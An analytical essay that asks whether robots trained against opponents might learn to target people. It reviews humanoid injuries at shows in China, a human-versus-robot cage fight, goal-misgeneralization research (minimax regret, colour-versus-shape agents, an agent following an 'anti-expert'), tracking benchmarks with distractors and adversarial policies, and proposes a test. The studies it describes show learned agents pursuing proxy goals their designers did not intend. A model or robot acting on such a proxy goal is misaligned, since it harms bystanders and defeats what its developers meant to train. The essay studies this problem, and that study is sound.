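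The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) also relied on a planner that predicts the ball's path. It kept up rallies of up to 106 shots with people, and two such robots could also rally with each other. Winning against a person, or keeping a rally going, is therefore poor evidence that a robot represents the person at all. The Berkeley chases are much better evidence of whom a robot would go after than Ace's results, though Ace's are far more impressive.

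### Injuries at robot shows

Robots have also hit people who never agreed to compete with them. None of the known incidents involved an autonomous policy targeting a person. This offers limited reassurance about robots trained against opponents, because most of the robots involved were dancing or performing kung fu, and there is no sign that they had such training. Robots that do have it are mostly in laboratories and cages, where they meet few bystanders. The news reports also don't include the robots' logs, so judgments about cause rely on footage, witnesses and the occasional admission.

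The worst injury happened in November 2025, when a robot performing at the science museum in Xiangyang, in China's Hubei province, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The case drew wide attention only the following August, when China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) published *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). Its cause is also the best documented. The museum said that the operator, a trainee stationed there by a technology company, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot by mistake. So the kick resulted from the operator's error, and the robot had not selected the girl as a target.

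OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, describes a robot that kicked an engineer while copying human movements in real time. This kick also seems to have been driven by a person's movements. A robot in that mode can hit anyone within reach of the copied movement without having any representation of them.

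The best-known case is harder to classify. On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a humanoid robot in a blue wig was performing kung fu at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. It spun around and kicked a boy in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but wasn't seriously hurt.

Accounts differ on what was controlling the robot. A parent said the park's manager was operating it, according to a report by the mainland newspaper Dahe Daily that the Hong Kong news site HK01 relayed in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地* (2026). Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, cites the Yonhap news agency, places the show among popular events where robots perform programmed moves, and says the boy leaned in close during the robot's spinning kick. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* treats the exact cause as not established and identifies the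 robot only as "likely" a Unitree G1.

Both accounts could be right, since an operator may steer a robot around and press a button to start a stored kick. The robot's behaviour afterwards might help to show how it was being controlled, but the reports conflict on that too. According to 星岛头条's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), the robot stopped performing at once and backed away, which could mean that an operator had noticed. According to the Greek site Enikos, which cites the New York Post in *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί σε επίδειξη στην Κίνα* (2026), it briefly lost its balance, took a few steps back and continued its programme, which would fit a stored routine. The retreat alone is weak evidence for either explanation, because a robot that has just kicked something solid may have to step back to stay upright.

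The park has not clarified this. When Dahe Daily called, someone hung up, which 星岛头条 also reported. The park also posted videos of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its master, Zhang Sanfeng, a legendary martial artist. On either account, the kick came from a pilot's command or a stored routine, and the robot did not choose a target. The robot could instead have been running a policy trained to fight an opponent, but none of these reports suggests that it was, and the operator of a children's show would have little reason to install one.

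A dancing robot that slapped a child in Shaanxi province in March 2026 was probably also replaying a routine. According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), the robot failed to detect the child and continued to dance. The summary, which is AI-generated, calls this a malfunction. But if the routine had no input for people, there was nothing to malfunction. (Lim mentions a March injury at a festival in "Shanxi", also caused by a dancing robot's arm. This is probably the same event, since the names of the two provinces differ by one letter in English.)

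Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China* describes the robot in the Shaanxi footage veering toward the spectators, arms extended, just before the slap. A stored arm movement doesn't explain the veering, and viewers could easily take it for pursuit. They could do the same with an incident in Chengdu in February 2026, when a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path and moved toward the crowd. It knocked over an elderly person in the front row, who suffered soft-tissue bruising, 中国新闻周刊 reported.

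The Chengdu case is the closest on record to a robot pursuing a person, but the evidence that it did so is thin. The robot was supposed to follow a path, so it had no evident need for an opponent input. Spectators often stand on several sides of a show, so a robot that drifts off course in most directions will reach one of them. Showing that the robot selected the person would require evidence that it changed direction when they moved, and the report describes only one collision with a person who couldn't get out of the way in time. A steering or localization fault is more likely, although nobody has published the cause.

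Falls can look aggressive too. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks while performers backed away. NDTV attributes the fall to the robot "getting confused" by the number of people around it but cites no technical finding. A routine that kept running after the robot lost its balance would look the same, and repeated attempts to get up might too.

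Loaded words such as "attack" add to the confusion. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 attacking a person who had held out a hand at a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, and attributes the attack to a programming or sensor error. A sensor error would make this a case of mistaken identity only if the robot had some opponent to mistake the person for, and nothing in the summary indicates that it did.

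More injuries of this kind seem likely whatever happens in research on competing robots. China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and 中国新闻周刊 cites a forecast of more than 10 billion in 2026. An amusement-park manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it, and that the remote control is very easy to learn. Neither the Urumqi park nor the Chengdu plaza had a physical barrier. The manager's own park clears people away before any large movement and has a safety attendant at every show. These precautions work equally well against a pilot's mistake and a stored kick, so operators can adopt them without knowing which one caused the boy in Urumqi to be hit.

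### Robots that were supposed to be fighting

A robot lost its head in a URKL bout in July 2026, but it hurt no one. The organisers said that it finished the match using core systems in its torso, and presented this as proof of its durability, Global Times reported. All 32 teams in the league use the same model, the 1.73-metre T800, so other robots in the league could presumably also finish a match without a head. The report doesn't specify whether a pilot was controlling the robot.

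If the lost sensors had also included the cameras that the robot would use to notice a person, it would immediately have become more dangerous to people near the cage, even though its policy had not changed. A pilot outside the cage could still see a technician approaching, but an autonomous robot would need other sensors or an outside signal to make it stop. The organisers treated fighting on as an achievement, but a sensible rule would be to halt any autonomous fighter that loses the sensors it uses to detect people.

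In one widely reported case, a robot hit a person because its human operator meant it to. On 18 September 2026, the fight company REK put the influencer Frankie LaPenna in a cage in San Francisco with three humanoids, one after another. LaPenna wore a helmet, padding and spiked gloves and had signed a full waiver. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to the video's description, LaPenna and the robots' operator, Nick, were both told to try their best.

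The second robot, billed at 6 feet and 200 pounds, landed several hard kicks, one of which knocked LaPenna across the mat. It fell while throwing another kick, and its head came off. LaPenna beat two of the three robots and, exhausted, called off the last fight. REK's chief executive, Cix Liv, said the only injury was to LaPenna's hand, from punching metal. The bouts show that a humanoid can land heavy blows on a moving person when a human aims them, but they are not evidence of what a trained policy would aim at. LaPenna was also a willing opponent.

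On 23 September, California's State Athletic Commission sent REK a cease-and-desist order over the fight. The commission stated that any boxing or mixed martial arts contest "involving any human" in California needs its approval, and that holding one without a licence or permit is a misdemeanour. Liv replied that the law applies to contests between "two persons" and that a robot isn't one. Neither argument depends on whether a pilot or a policy controls the robot. The order doesn't seem to cover fights between two robots, which REK has since gone back to staging, although referees and technicians may stand close to those too.

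Liv told the Los Angeles Times that REK is avoiding fights between humans and robots for now but eventually plans to hold more, perhaps in Las Vegas. If a policy replaces the pilot in such a fight, the robot's target will be a person, as it is for the Berkeley pursuer with its detector set to PERSON. Distinguishing people from robots would then not be enough to protect the referee. The robot would also have to track which person had agreed to the fight, which the Berkeley system did not do.

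## Why a robot may learn to pursue any moving body instead of its opponent

The Berkeley robot chases people when an engineer sets its detector to PERSON. A robot might also chase people without anyone choosing that setting, if its training rewarded a broader goal as much as the intended one. For example, developers might train a grey, four-legged robot to play tag, always against an identical robot that it finds in camera images. They want it to catch its opponent, but in training it would earn exactly the same reward by catching whatever moves, or anything grey with four legs.

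The difference shows only when something new enters the square. If a person walks through, a robot that catches whatever moves may chase them. A robot that looks for grey four-legged shapes will not, but it might pounce on a spare robot standing switched off in the corner.

More training on the same kind of episodes can't determine which of these goals the robot learns. Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

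A robot can learn to pursue any moving body instead of its opponent only if its policy can tell bodies apart, which RoboStriker's can't. A robot that steers by camera images, or that receives a list of nearby bodies and has to learn which one to pursue, could learn either goal.

### How rare bystanders have to be in training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out a condition under which ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. They compare a true goal, the reward the designers intend, with a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. For the tag robot, the true goal could be to catch the other robot, and the proxy goal to catch any moving body. Returns range from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest.

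A level is one complete setup of the environment, such as a particular starting arrangement of robots, hurdles and people. The expected regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the true goal and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Regret is therefore the return that the policy misses out on.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at the proxy goal is also best at the true goal. Training there never discourages the proxy goal. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best at the proxy goal has a regret of more than C on the true goal. Adding a bystander can make a level C-distinguishing only if the bystander is easier to catch than the opponent. If the bystander is at the far end of the square, the quickest way to catch a moving body may still be to catch the opponent, and the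 robot learns nothing about whom to prefer.

Suppose that a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so suppose also that it stops at a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, then by Theorem 1 at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal as well as possible in deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

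If a tag robot meets bystanders in 0.2% of training episodes and 90% of episodes in use, and the bystander is always the easier catch, then α = 0.002 and β = 0.9. If training stops within 1% of the best return, then ε = 0.01. With C = 0.5, the condition holds by a wide margin.

Now consider a policy that always chases the easiest moving body. In the 99.8% of training episodes without a bystander, it does as well as any policy could. In the other 0.2% it can lose at most 1, the whole range of the return, so its average loss in training is at most

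0.002 × 1 = 0.002

which is well within the permitted 0.01. In use, it can lose more than 0.5 in each of the 90% of episodes with a bystander, for an average loss of more than

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

If a perfect chaser would score 1, this one would score less than 0.55, even though its training scores looked almost perfect.

Developers could rule this policy out with more exact training or more bystanders. If the policy loses more than 0.5 in every training episode with a bystander, it loses more than 0.001 on average, so training that got within 0.001 of the best return would exclude it. Making the bystander the easier catch in 2% of training episodes would also exclude it, because the average loss would then be more than 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Even then, training could produce a robot that chases bystanders some of the time.

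Published descriptions of MAX and the boxing robots mention no bystanders in training. If there were none, α was zero. In an image-based robot trained the same way, a policy that chased any moving body would score as well in training as one that chased only the opponent, so even perfect training would not rule it out.

C measures lost reward, which can be very different from harm. A robot trained with the boxing reward of Rho and colleagues would lose only time by hitting a third body. If it knocked down a referee on its way to a win, its regret would be small, so the episode would barely discourage it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

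The theorem also proves only that a bad policy is possible. Policies that chase only the opponent meet the same training standard, and the proof doesn't show which kind a learning algorithm would find. It leaves out inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others that score equally well. Judging how likely a robot is to chase people requires looking at what networks learn in practice.

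### Colour, shape and luck

Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected networks to learn a proxy goal if it relies on simpler features than the intended goal, suits the network's biases or supplies reward more often. In one of their experiments, a simulated mouse learned to run through mazes to a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time. To test whether it had learned to follow colour or shape, they then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 tests the mouse went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it. If the grey tag robot generalized by colour in the same way, a technician in grey overalls would be at more risk than one in red.

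Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent's choice had less to do with colour as people see it than with the software shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent received it. The shrinking made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth. So they redrew both objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. They trained more than a thousand agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

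The first hundred agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others went for the gem.

The likely reason is that an agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line with either the red or the green grid. Against a black background, an agent that happened to rely on the green grid could detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it would go to the gem. In a further test on black backgrounds, the agents' choices between red and green lines explained only 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line.

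A few agents behaved unlike any of the others. Of 512 that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing a robot's safety around a bystander therefore covers only the policy tested. If the developers retrain the robot with the same code and a new seed, it could respond to people differently, so they would have to test it again.

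Real images rarely contain pure colours, so robots are unlikely to divide this neatly by colour channel. But luck probably affects what robots learn too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite other work in which retraining a model with a new random seed left its ordinary test scores the same but changed its behaviour on unfamiliar data.

### How closely a body must resemble the opponent

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. They trained each agent to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. They then tested it in mazes containing two objects each, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes that had never been goals. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object,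 so the experiment shows whether an agent ignores an unfamiliar object as well as which of two it prefers. This makes it more useful for judging the risk to bystanders.

The cue depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. To describe such patterns, Brown and Young fitted a model in which every object has a value for the agent, and a value below zero means that the agent is more likely to let time run out than to go to the object. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on goal g, the value of another object o, relative to the goal's own value, is

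(o · Mg) / (g · Mg)

Here o and g list each object's features, and M is a table of how strongly training on one feature carries over to another. Its entry for crosses with crosses is 8.88, compared with 4.52 for red with red. Applying the formula to an agent trained on a red cross gives these values:

| Object | What it shares with the red cross | Value relative to the red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | Shape | 0.63 |
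| Red ring | Colour | 0.25 |
| Blue ring | Nothing | −0.13 |

Under this model, the agent should therefore keep some interest in a partial match and tend to ignore an object that shares neither feature. The agents' behaviour fits this, since on average they did not pursue most of the objects. This suggests that they learned to pursue one specific target and things that looked like it, but not every object in the maze.

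The results don't support a general rule that networks rely on colour or on shape. The studies used different networks, image sizes and objects, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree. Brown and Young used only one network design and one seed per agent, but they used more than a hundred training sequences, so chance results in a few agents are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

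If a robot does recognize its opponent mainly by shape, the danger to people depends on what that opponent looks like. A robot trained to play tag against a four-legged robot might well ignore people, since they look little like its opponent. But a robot trained to box against a humanoid might mistake a referee for its opponent, because both have a head, two arms and an upright torso.

Some of the agents also had a second round of training with a different goal. The more colours and shapes an agent had met as goals, the more objects it pursued. Features of the first goal kept some value for the agent even if the second goal lacked them. Training a robot against opponents of many shapes and colours, so that it can cope with a new one, might therefore also make it more likely to pursue a person.

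The order of training could also matter. If an image-based boxer trained first against a standing target, as RoboStriker did, it might keep some tendency to hit figures that only stand there, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Whether networks respond to movement or life

The objects in these mazes stood still, so the results can't show whether a network would learn to pursue whatever moves. Motion isn't the simplest cue for a robot with a camera on its body, because the whole image moves when the robot turns or runs, and the policy has to separate the opponent's movement from the robot's.

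Research suggests that video networks tend to tie movement to appearance. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) compared such networks with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. They trained a decoder, a small program that extracts information from a network or brain recording, to report which way an object in an ordinary video was moving. They then replaced the object and its surroundings with random pixels that followed the original motion. The decoder still worked on the monkeys' brain activity, but it did no better than chance on the video networks.

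In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) tested neural networks on point-light displays, in which a few white dots mark the joints of a moving person. People recognize the actions easily, but networks trained on ordinary video did only slightly better than chance. A network that received only optical flow, a measure of how each part of the image shifts between frames, was up to 29% more accurate than existing models. So a robot whose policy uses optical flow is probably more likely to learn a goal based on movement, regardless of who is moving.

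None of these networks had learned to chase anything. A pursuit policy earns more reward if it can detect which way its target is heading, so it might learn more about movement than a network that only labels videos. But training would do little to make it separate movement from the opponent's appearance if the two always occurred together.

A policy can also learn a broad goal that doesn't depend on movement. The soccer robots of Tirumala and colleagues would have done poorly to treat every moving thing as the opponent, because the ball moved too. But they could have correctly identified the opponent as anything that was neither the ball nor part of the usual background, and a person on the pitch also fits that description.

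Perhaps a network could learn to pursue living things, or things that act on purpose. Image networks represent something like the difference between animals and objects, but they apply it differently from people. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, studied objects made to look like animals, such as cuddly toys. The human visual cortex groups these lookalikes with animals, but a standard image network grouped them with other objects. Training the network to separate animals from objects, or to recognize faces and bodies, didn't change this. The network grouped the lookalikes with animals only after training on examples in which they were labelled that way.

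A robot dog is an object made to look like an animal, so a network trained on ordinary photographs would probably group it with objects rather than with people, making the two harder to confuse. This fits the Berkeley team's experience that a detector set to ANIMAL often made mistakes with a four-legged robot. The obvious fix would be to train the detector on pictures of robot dogs labelled as animals, but if a policy then used the detector's features, living things might look more like opponents to it.

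Newer, more general models aren't necessarily better at recognizing living things by their movement. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models that handle both text and video often mistook point-light displays of walking people for constellations or rotating lines.

No published study seems to have looked for representations of living things or other agents in a policy trained by self-play. Such a policy would probably represent the opponent, because it has to predict what the opponent will do. But if every opponent is a robot and the simulation contains nothing alive, the reward never depends on whether a body is alive.

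The narrow goal therefore seems more likely than chasing anything that moves for an image-based robot trained against a single model of four-legged robot. I am much less confident about a humanoid boxer, or a robot trained against many kinds of body. Even a robot with a narrow goal, which wouldn't target people, could still hit someone who got in its way.

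## Simulated agents that had to choose the right target among several

Researchers have trained simulated robots in contests to follow one moving target, then counted how often the robots stay with it when similar bodies are nearby. These experiments are the closest available test of what a network trained against an opponent does when someone else walks into view. However, the robots follow their targets without striking them, and the other bodies usually look much more like the target than a person looks like a robot.

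### A game that rewards distractors for taking the target's place

In *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a tracker in a game against a target and up to four distractors. The tracker tries to keep the target at a set distance and angle, and the target tries to get away. The distractors resemble the target and help it escape by confusing the tracker or blocking its view.

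For each of these characters, the game calculates how far it is from the spot where the tracker wants the target to be:

d = |ρ − ρ*| / ρmax + |θ − θ*| / θmax

Here ρ is the character's distance from the tracker, and θ is its angle from the direction the tracker faces. The starred values describe the desired spot, and the maximum values put distance and angle on a common scale. The rewards at each step are:

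tracker: 1 − d(target)

target: d(target) − 1

each distractor: d(target) − 1 − d(distractor)

Suppose the target is close to the desired spot (d = 0.2) and a distractor is far from that spot (d = 1). The tracker gets 0.8 and the distractor gets −1.8. If the tracker then turns to follow the distractor, the distractor's d might fall to 0 while the target's rises to 1.5, which gives the tracker −0.5 and the distractor 0.5. A distractor therefore earns most by standing where the target should be while the target is somewhere else. Every character also loses 1 for a collision. When the team removed that penalty, the distractors learned to surround and block the tracker instead of confusing it.

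Learning this game directly from camera images is inefficient, so Zhong and colleagues trained the tracker in two stages. First, a teacher tracker played the game with everyone's exact position as its input, and the team saved versions of its adversaries during this stage. Then a student tracker, which receives only camera images, played against those saved adversaries. At every step, the student learned to match the action the teacher would have taken. Because the game followed the student's actions, the student also practised recovering from its own mistakes.

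The main test was in a plain virtual room, where the target and distractors walked to random places. A run counted as a success only if the tracker followed the target to the end. The team compared their tracker with DiMP, an off-the-shelf program that follows an object through video, paired with a simple controller that steered. They also compared it with AD-VAT, an earlier tracker trained against a single target that was itself learning to escape. Each percentage comes from 100 runs.

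| Tracker | No distractors | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (exact positions) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student (camera images) | 100% | 88% | 76% | 54% |
| DiMP | 100% | 76% | 59% | 26% |
| AD-VAT | 100% | 62% | 50% | 16% |

With no distractors, all four trackers were perfect. The teacher stayed perfect with four distractors, so the student's failures probably come from having to find the right body in an image and have little to do with how well it can chase.

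AD-VAT's result is the most relevant to competitive robots. It had trained against one opponent, and when Zhong and colleagues watched its runs, they found that it tended to follow moving objects in view without identifying which was the target. The training software randomized the look of the target and the background, so the tracker had no fixed appearance to learn, and movement was one of the few cues that stayed the same. An image-based robot that always faces the same model of opponent seems unlikely to learn this behaviour, but a developer who varied the opponent's colours and textures to make the robot more adaptable could get the same result. The evidence comes only from watching runs, and nobody counted how often AD-VAT followed each body.

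Adding two randomly walking distractors to AD-VAT's training barely helped, leaving its success rate with four distractors at 18%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the distractors seldom getting in the way during training. This fits the theory that training does little to discourage a proxy goal when few episodes distinguish it from the intended goal.

A failed run doesn't always mean that the tracker followed the wrong body. The student failed mainly when distractors surrounded it and either hid the target completely or blocked the way. More worryingly, when a distractor hid the target, the off-the-shelf trackers mistook the distractor for the target and followed it, usually losing the real one for good. A referee who steps between two boxing robots would hide one from the other in the same way. However, the referee would look much less like a robot than these distractors looked like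 their target, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to how often a robot would make that mistake.

### Following one person among several

Newer trackers perform much better. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares trackers in Gym-UnrealCV, a set of virtual scenes that includes a test with distractors identical to the target. AD-VAT completed 12% of those runs, while the tracker from *TrackVLA++* (2025) completed 92%. TrackVLA++ is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learned by copying demonstrations, without training against an opponent.

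*TrackVLA* (2025), the predecessor of TrackVLA++, came with a harder test called EVT-Bench. A simulated robot has to follow a person who matches a description, for example of their clothes, and finish 1 to 3 metres away, facing them. TrackVLA succeeded in 85.1% of runs when the target was alone and 57.6% when similar-looking people were around. With similar-looking people around, TrackVLA++ reached 74.0% and *ABot-N1* (2026) reported 67.4%. *CoMaTrack* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest rate, 74.2%, which still means failing in about a quarter of runs.

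None of these figures measures how often a tracker followed the wrong person. *TRACE* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, by sorting a small tracker's failures in one evaluation of 1,380 runs with distractors. The tracker failed in 814 runs. In 358 of these it followed the target for a while and then fell too far behind, and in 116 it collided while following. Only 86 failures, or 6% of all runs, fell into a category that includes switching to another person, and that category also includes losing sight of the target.

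Lyu and colleagues conclude that the tracker's main weakness was losing the target early, and that following the wrong person was less common. They also warn against using their categories to measure how often the tracker switched to the wrong person. The true number of switches could be higher than 86, because a tracker that follows the wrong person soon ends up too far from the right one, and the failure might be counted in a different category.

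To make the tracker more persistent, the researchers froze the parts of the network that recognize the target and used reinforcement learning to retrain only the part that plans movements. Success with distractors rose from 41.4% to 44.0%, but collisions also rose, from 11.0% to 13.8% of runs. The robot was no more likely to pick the wrong person, but it followed whomever it picked for longer. In one further training run, which doubled the collision penalty and made other changes, success stayed the same and collisions rose by another 7 percentage points. Self-play also rewards persistence, so a robot trained that way could become more dangerous to people it misidentifies, even if it doesn't misidentify people more often.

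The benchmark's collision rate, as Zhang and colleagues define it, counts only collisions with the target. A robot that knocked over a bystander on its way to the right person would not raise it.

Lyu and colleagues then added a small network that slows the robot when a collision seems likely, which cut the collision rate to 9.8%. But the simulator gave this network each person's position and identified the target. When the team used an ordinary person detector instead, the collision rate changed by only 0.22 points, less than the 0.29-point difference between identical versions of the tracker. A safeguard that works with perfect labels in simulation may therefore do nothing on a robot that has to detect people and identify its target itself.

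Mistakes also seem more likely after a sudden turn. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) abruptly rotated simulated robots, as a bump might, so that the person they were following left the camera's view. After the largest rotation, three trackers lost between 81% and 95% of their usual success rate. They turned back toward the person barely more often than chance, although the direction of the rotation could be recovered from their networks' internal activity. A punch could turn a boxing robot similarly, and it might then see the referee before its opponent. Zlotnikov and colleagues did not test what the trackers would do if somebody else came into view first.

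Software makes similar mistakes with video of real people. In *Face versus Body Tracking for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), software that labels each person in a robot's view made most of its errors in crowded scenes, where it switched labels between bodies 46 times. When two people cross, the boxes around their bodies overlap, and one person can get the other's label. A referee might get an opponent's label in the same way.

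CoMaTrack is the only one of these recent trackers that learned in a contest. Two simulated robot dogs follow the same person. The tracker gets the most reward for staying 2.25 metres from the person, and its rival gets the most for staying 1.25 metres away, so the rival tends to get in the way. The tracker also loses reward for coming too close to the rival. It therefore learned to approach a person and avoid a robot, the reverse of what a robot playing tag near a bystander should do. Its results suggest that training in a contest doesn't have to produce the same response to people and robots, at least if the reward differs for the two.

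### An agent that followed whoever took its partner's place

Tracking tests show what happens when a robot could respond to any of several bodies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had only one other body to respond to and kept responding in the same way after that body's role changed.

The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it shared the environment with an expert that knew the order. Following the expert was easier than finding the order by trial and error, and the trained agent usually got the order right on its first attempt.

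The experimenters then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles while losing more and more reward. It could have detected the problem, because its input included the reward it had just received. The reward was not at fault, since training had rewarded only correct visits, but following the partner had worked just as well in training as aiming for the correct order.

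In another test, the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near one edge of the map. It lost few points, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero. The agent that followed the anti-expert scored much lower because it was still competent.

This is good evidence that an agent can apply a learned response to whichever body fills a familiar role. A boxing robot might respond the same way to whatever stands opposite it when a bout begins. But the example doesn't show how different that body could be and still trigger the response, because the partner's route changed, not its body. The agent also never encountered an expert and an anti-expert together, so the example doesn't show which one it would have chosen.

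In another example from the same paper, agents in a simple grid game collected apples for reward while monsters chased them, and they could pick up shields for protection. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had been destroyed and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. A fighting robot that has only trained with an opponent in front of it could similarly keep fighting after its opponent has left the cage, which is when people are most likely to come in.

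### A game agent that fired at chickens

Shooting games are closer to boxing because the agent has to decide whom to harm. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent to play Counter-Strike from screen images. It learned from 95 hours of other people's matches and a few hours of play by a strong player. This version scored more kills per minute than the game's medium-difficulty computer players.

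A version that had learned only from the public matches sometimes fired at the harmless chickens that wander around the game's maps. This probably isn't evidence that an agent trained to fight had broadened its goal to include bystanders, because the agent had learned to copy human players' mouse and keyboard actions, without any reward for hitting things. Human players shoot the chickens for fun, and Pearce and Zhu list the habit among the agent's humanlike traits.

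They also report that the agent distinguished enemies from teammates. The main scores are kills per minute and kills per death, neither of which counts shots fired at a teammate, so they can't show how reliable the distinction was. The agent could have learned it from the recordings, where teammates were constantly in view and good players mostly didn't shoot at them. RoboStriker also learned its movements from recordings of boxers, but those presumably never showed a boxer stopping because somebody else had stepped in.

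### People don't move like training opponents

Even if a robot selected a person as its target, it might not respond as it would to its usual opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) showed that agents trained by self-play can respond unreliably to opponents whose movement is unlike anything in training. A robot's skill against familiar opponents is therefore a poor guide to what it would do near a person.

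In the tracking game, Zhong and colleagues trained another student against characters that followed simple scripts instead of the saved adversaries. With four scripted distractors, this student succeeded in 53% of runs, almost as often as the original student. Against a target and two distractors that had learned to mislead trackers, it succeeded in 8% of runs, compared with 44% for the original.

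People near a robot contest would move differently from the opponents the robot trained against. An opponent in self-play has the same joints and top speed as the robot and is trained to win. A technician may kneel with their back to the robot or carry a toolbox across its path, and a frightened spectator may freeze. Even people who agree to play can move in unfamiliar ways, such as the sidesteps that were absent from the Berkeley pursuit robot's training.

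Unfamiliar movement could make a robot hesitate or lose its balance, which might spare the person a well-aimed punch. But a heavy machine can also hurt someone while flailing or falling. The more immediate problem for testing what a robot has learned is that replacing a robot opponent with a person changes both movement and body shape. If the robot ignored the person, either change could be the reason.

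### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to put a robot trained by self-play in an arena with its usual opponent and a second body, then record which one it targeted. To choose between them, the policy would need camera images or a list of nearby bodies as input, which rules out RoboStriker.

For a robot that strikes, the second body should be a mannequin on a remote-controlled base. Live people could take part from behind a strong transparent barrier, which would let experimenters check that the robot responds to them as it does to the mannequin. Changing shape and movement separately would show which one matters:

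| Second body | How it moves | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a marked spot | Not at all | How often the robot reaches that spot by accident |
| Person-sized box | Along a path recorded from a person | Whether any moving object attracts the robot |
| Mannequin | Along the same path | Whether a human shape makes a difference |
| Mannequin | Along a path recorded from the opponent | Whether moving like the opponent makes a difference |
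| Spare robot of the opponent's model | Along the person's path | Whether the opponent's shape is enough by itself |

The second body should stand in a different direction from the opponent, so that the robot can't head for both at once or hit one on its way to the other. In many of the runs, the second body should also be closer to the robot than the opponent is, which makes it easier to catch. The experimenters should swap the two positions between runs in case the robot tends to turn one way. They should also repeat some runs with no opponent, as when a bout has ended.

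The main measure could be

E = P(robot goes to the second body) − P(robot goes to the same spot when it is empty)

where "goes to" means coming within striking distance before reaching the opponent. If the robot reached the mannequin in 12 of 100 runs and the empty spot in 2 of 100, E would be 0.10. In half the runs, the experimenters could also slide the second body a metre sideways once the robot had set off, to see whether the robot follows it. For a boxing robot, they should count punches as well, since it might approach a person without hitting them.

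A positive result still wouldn't show that self-play was the cause. The experimenters would also need to test a second policy on the same robot, one that had learned to walk to marked spots and had never faced an opponent. If it approached the mannequin just as often, training against opponents would not explain the result. To rule out perceptual error, they would also need to check the robot's logs and repeat the run with any wrong label corrected.

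Showing that a robot rarely makes this error would take many runs. If it never went for the second body in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an error. Those runs would also cover only one trained policy, so the experimenters would have to retrain the robot with other random seeds and repeat them.

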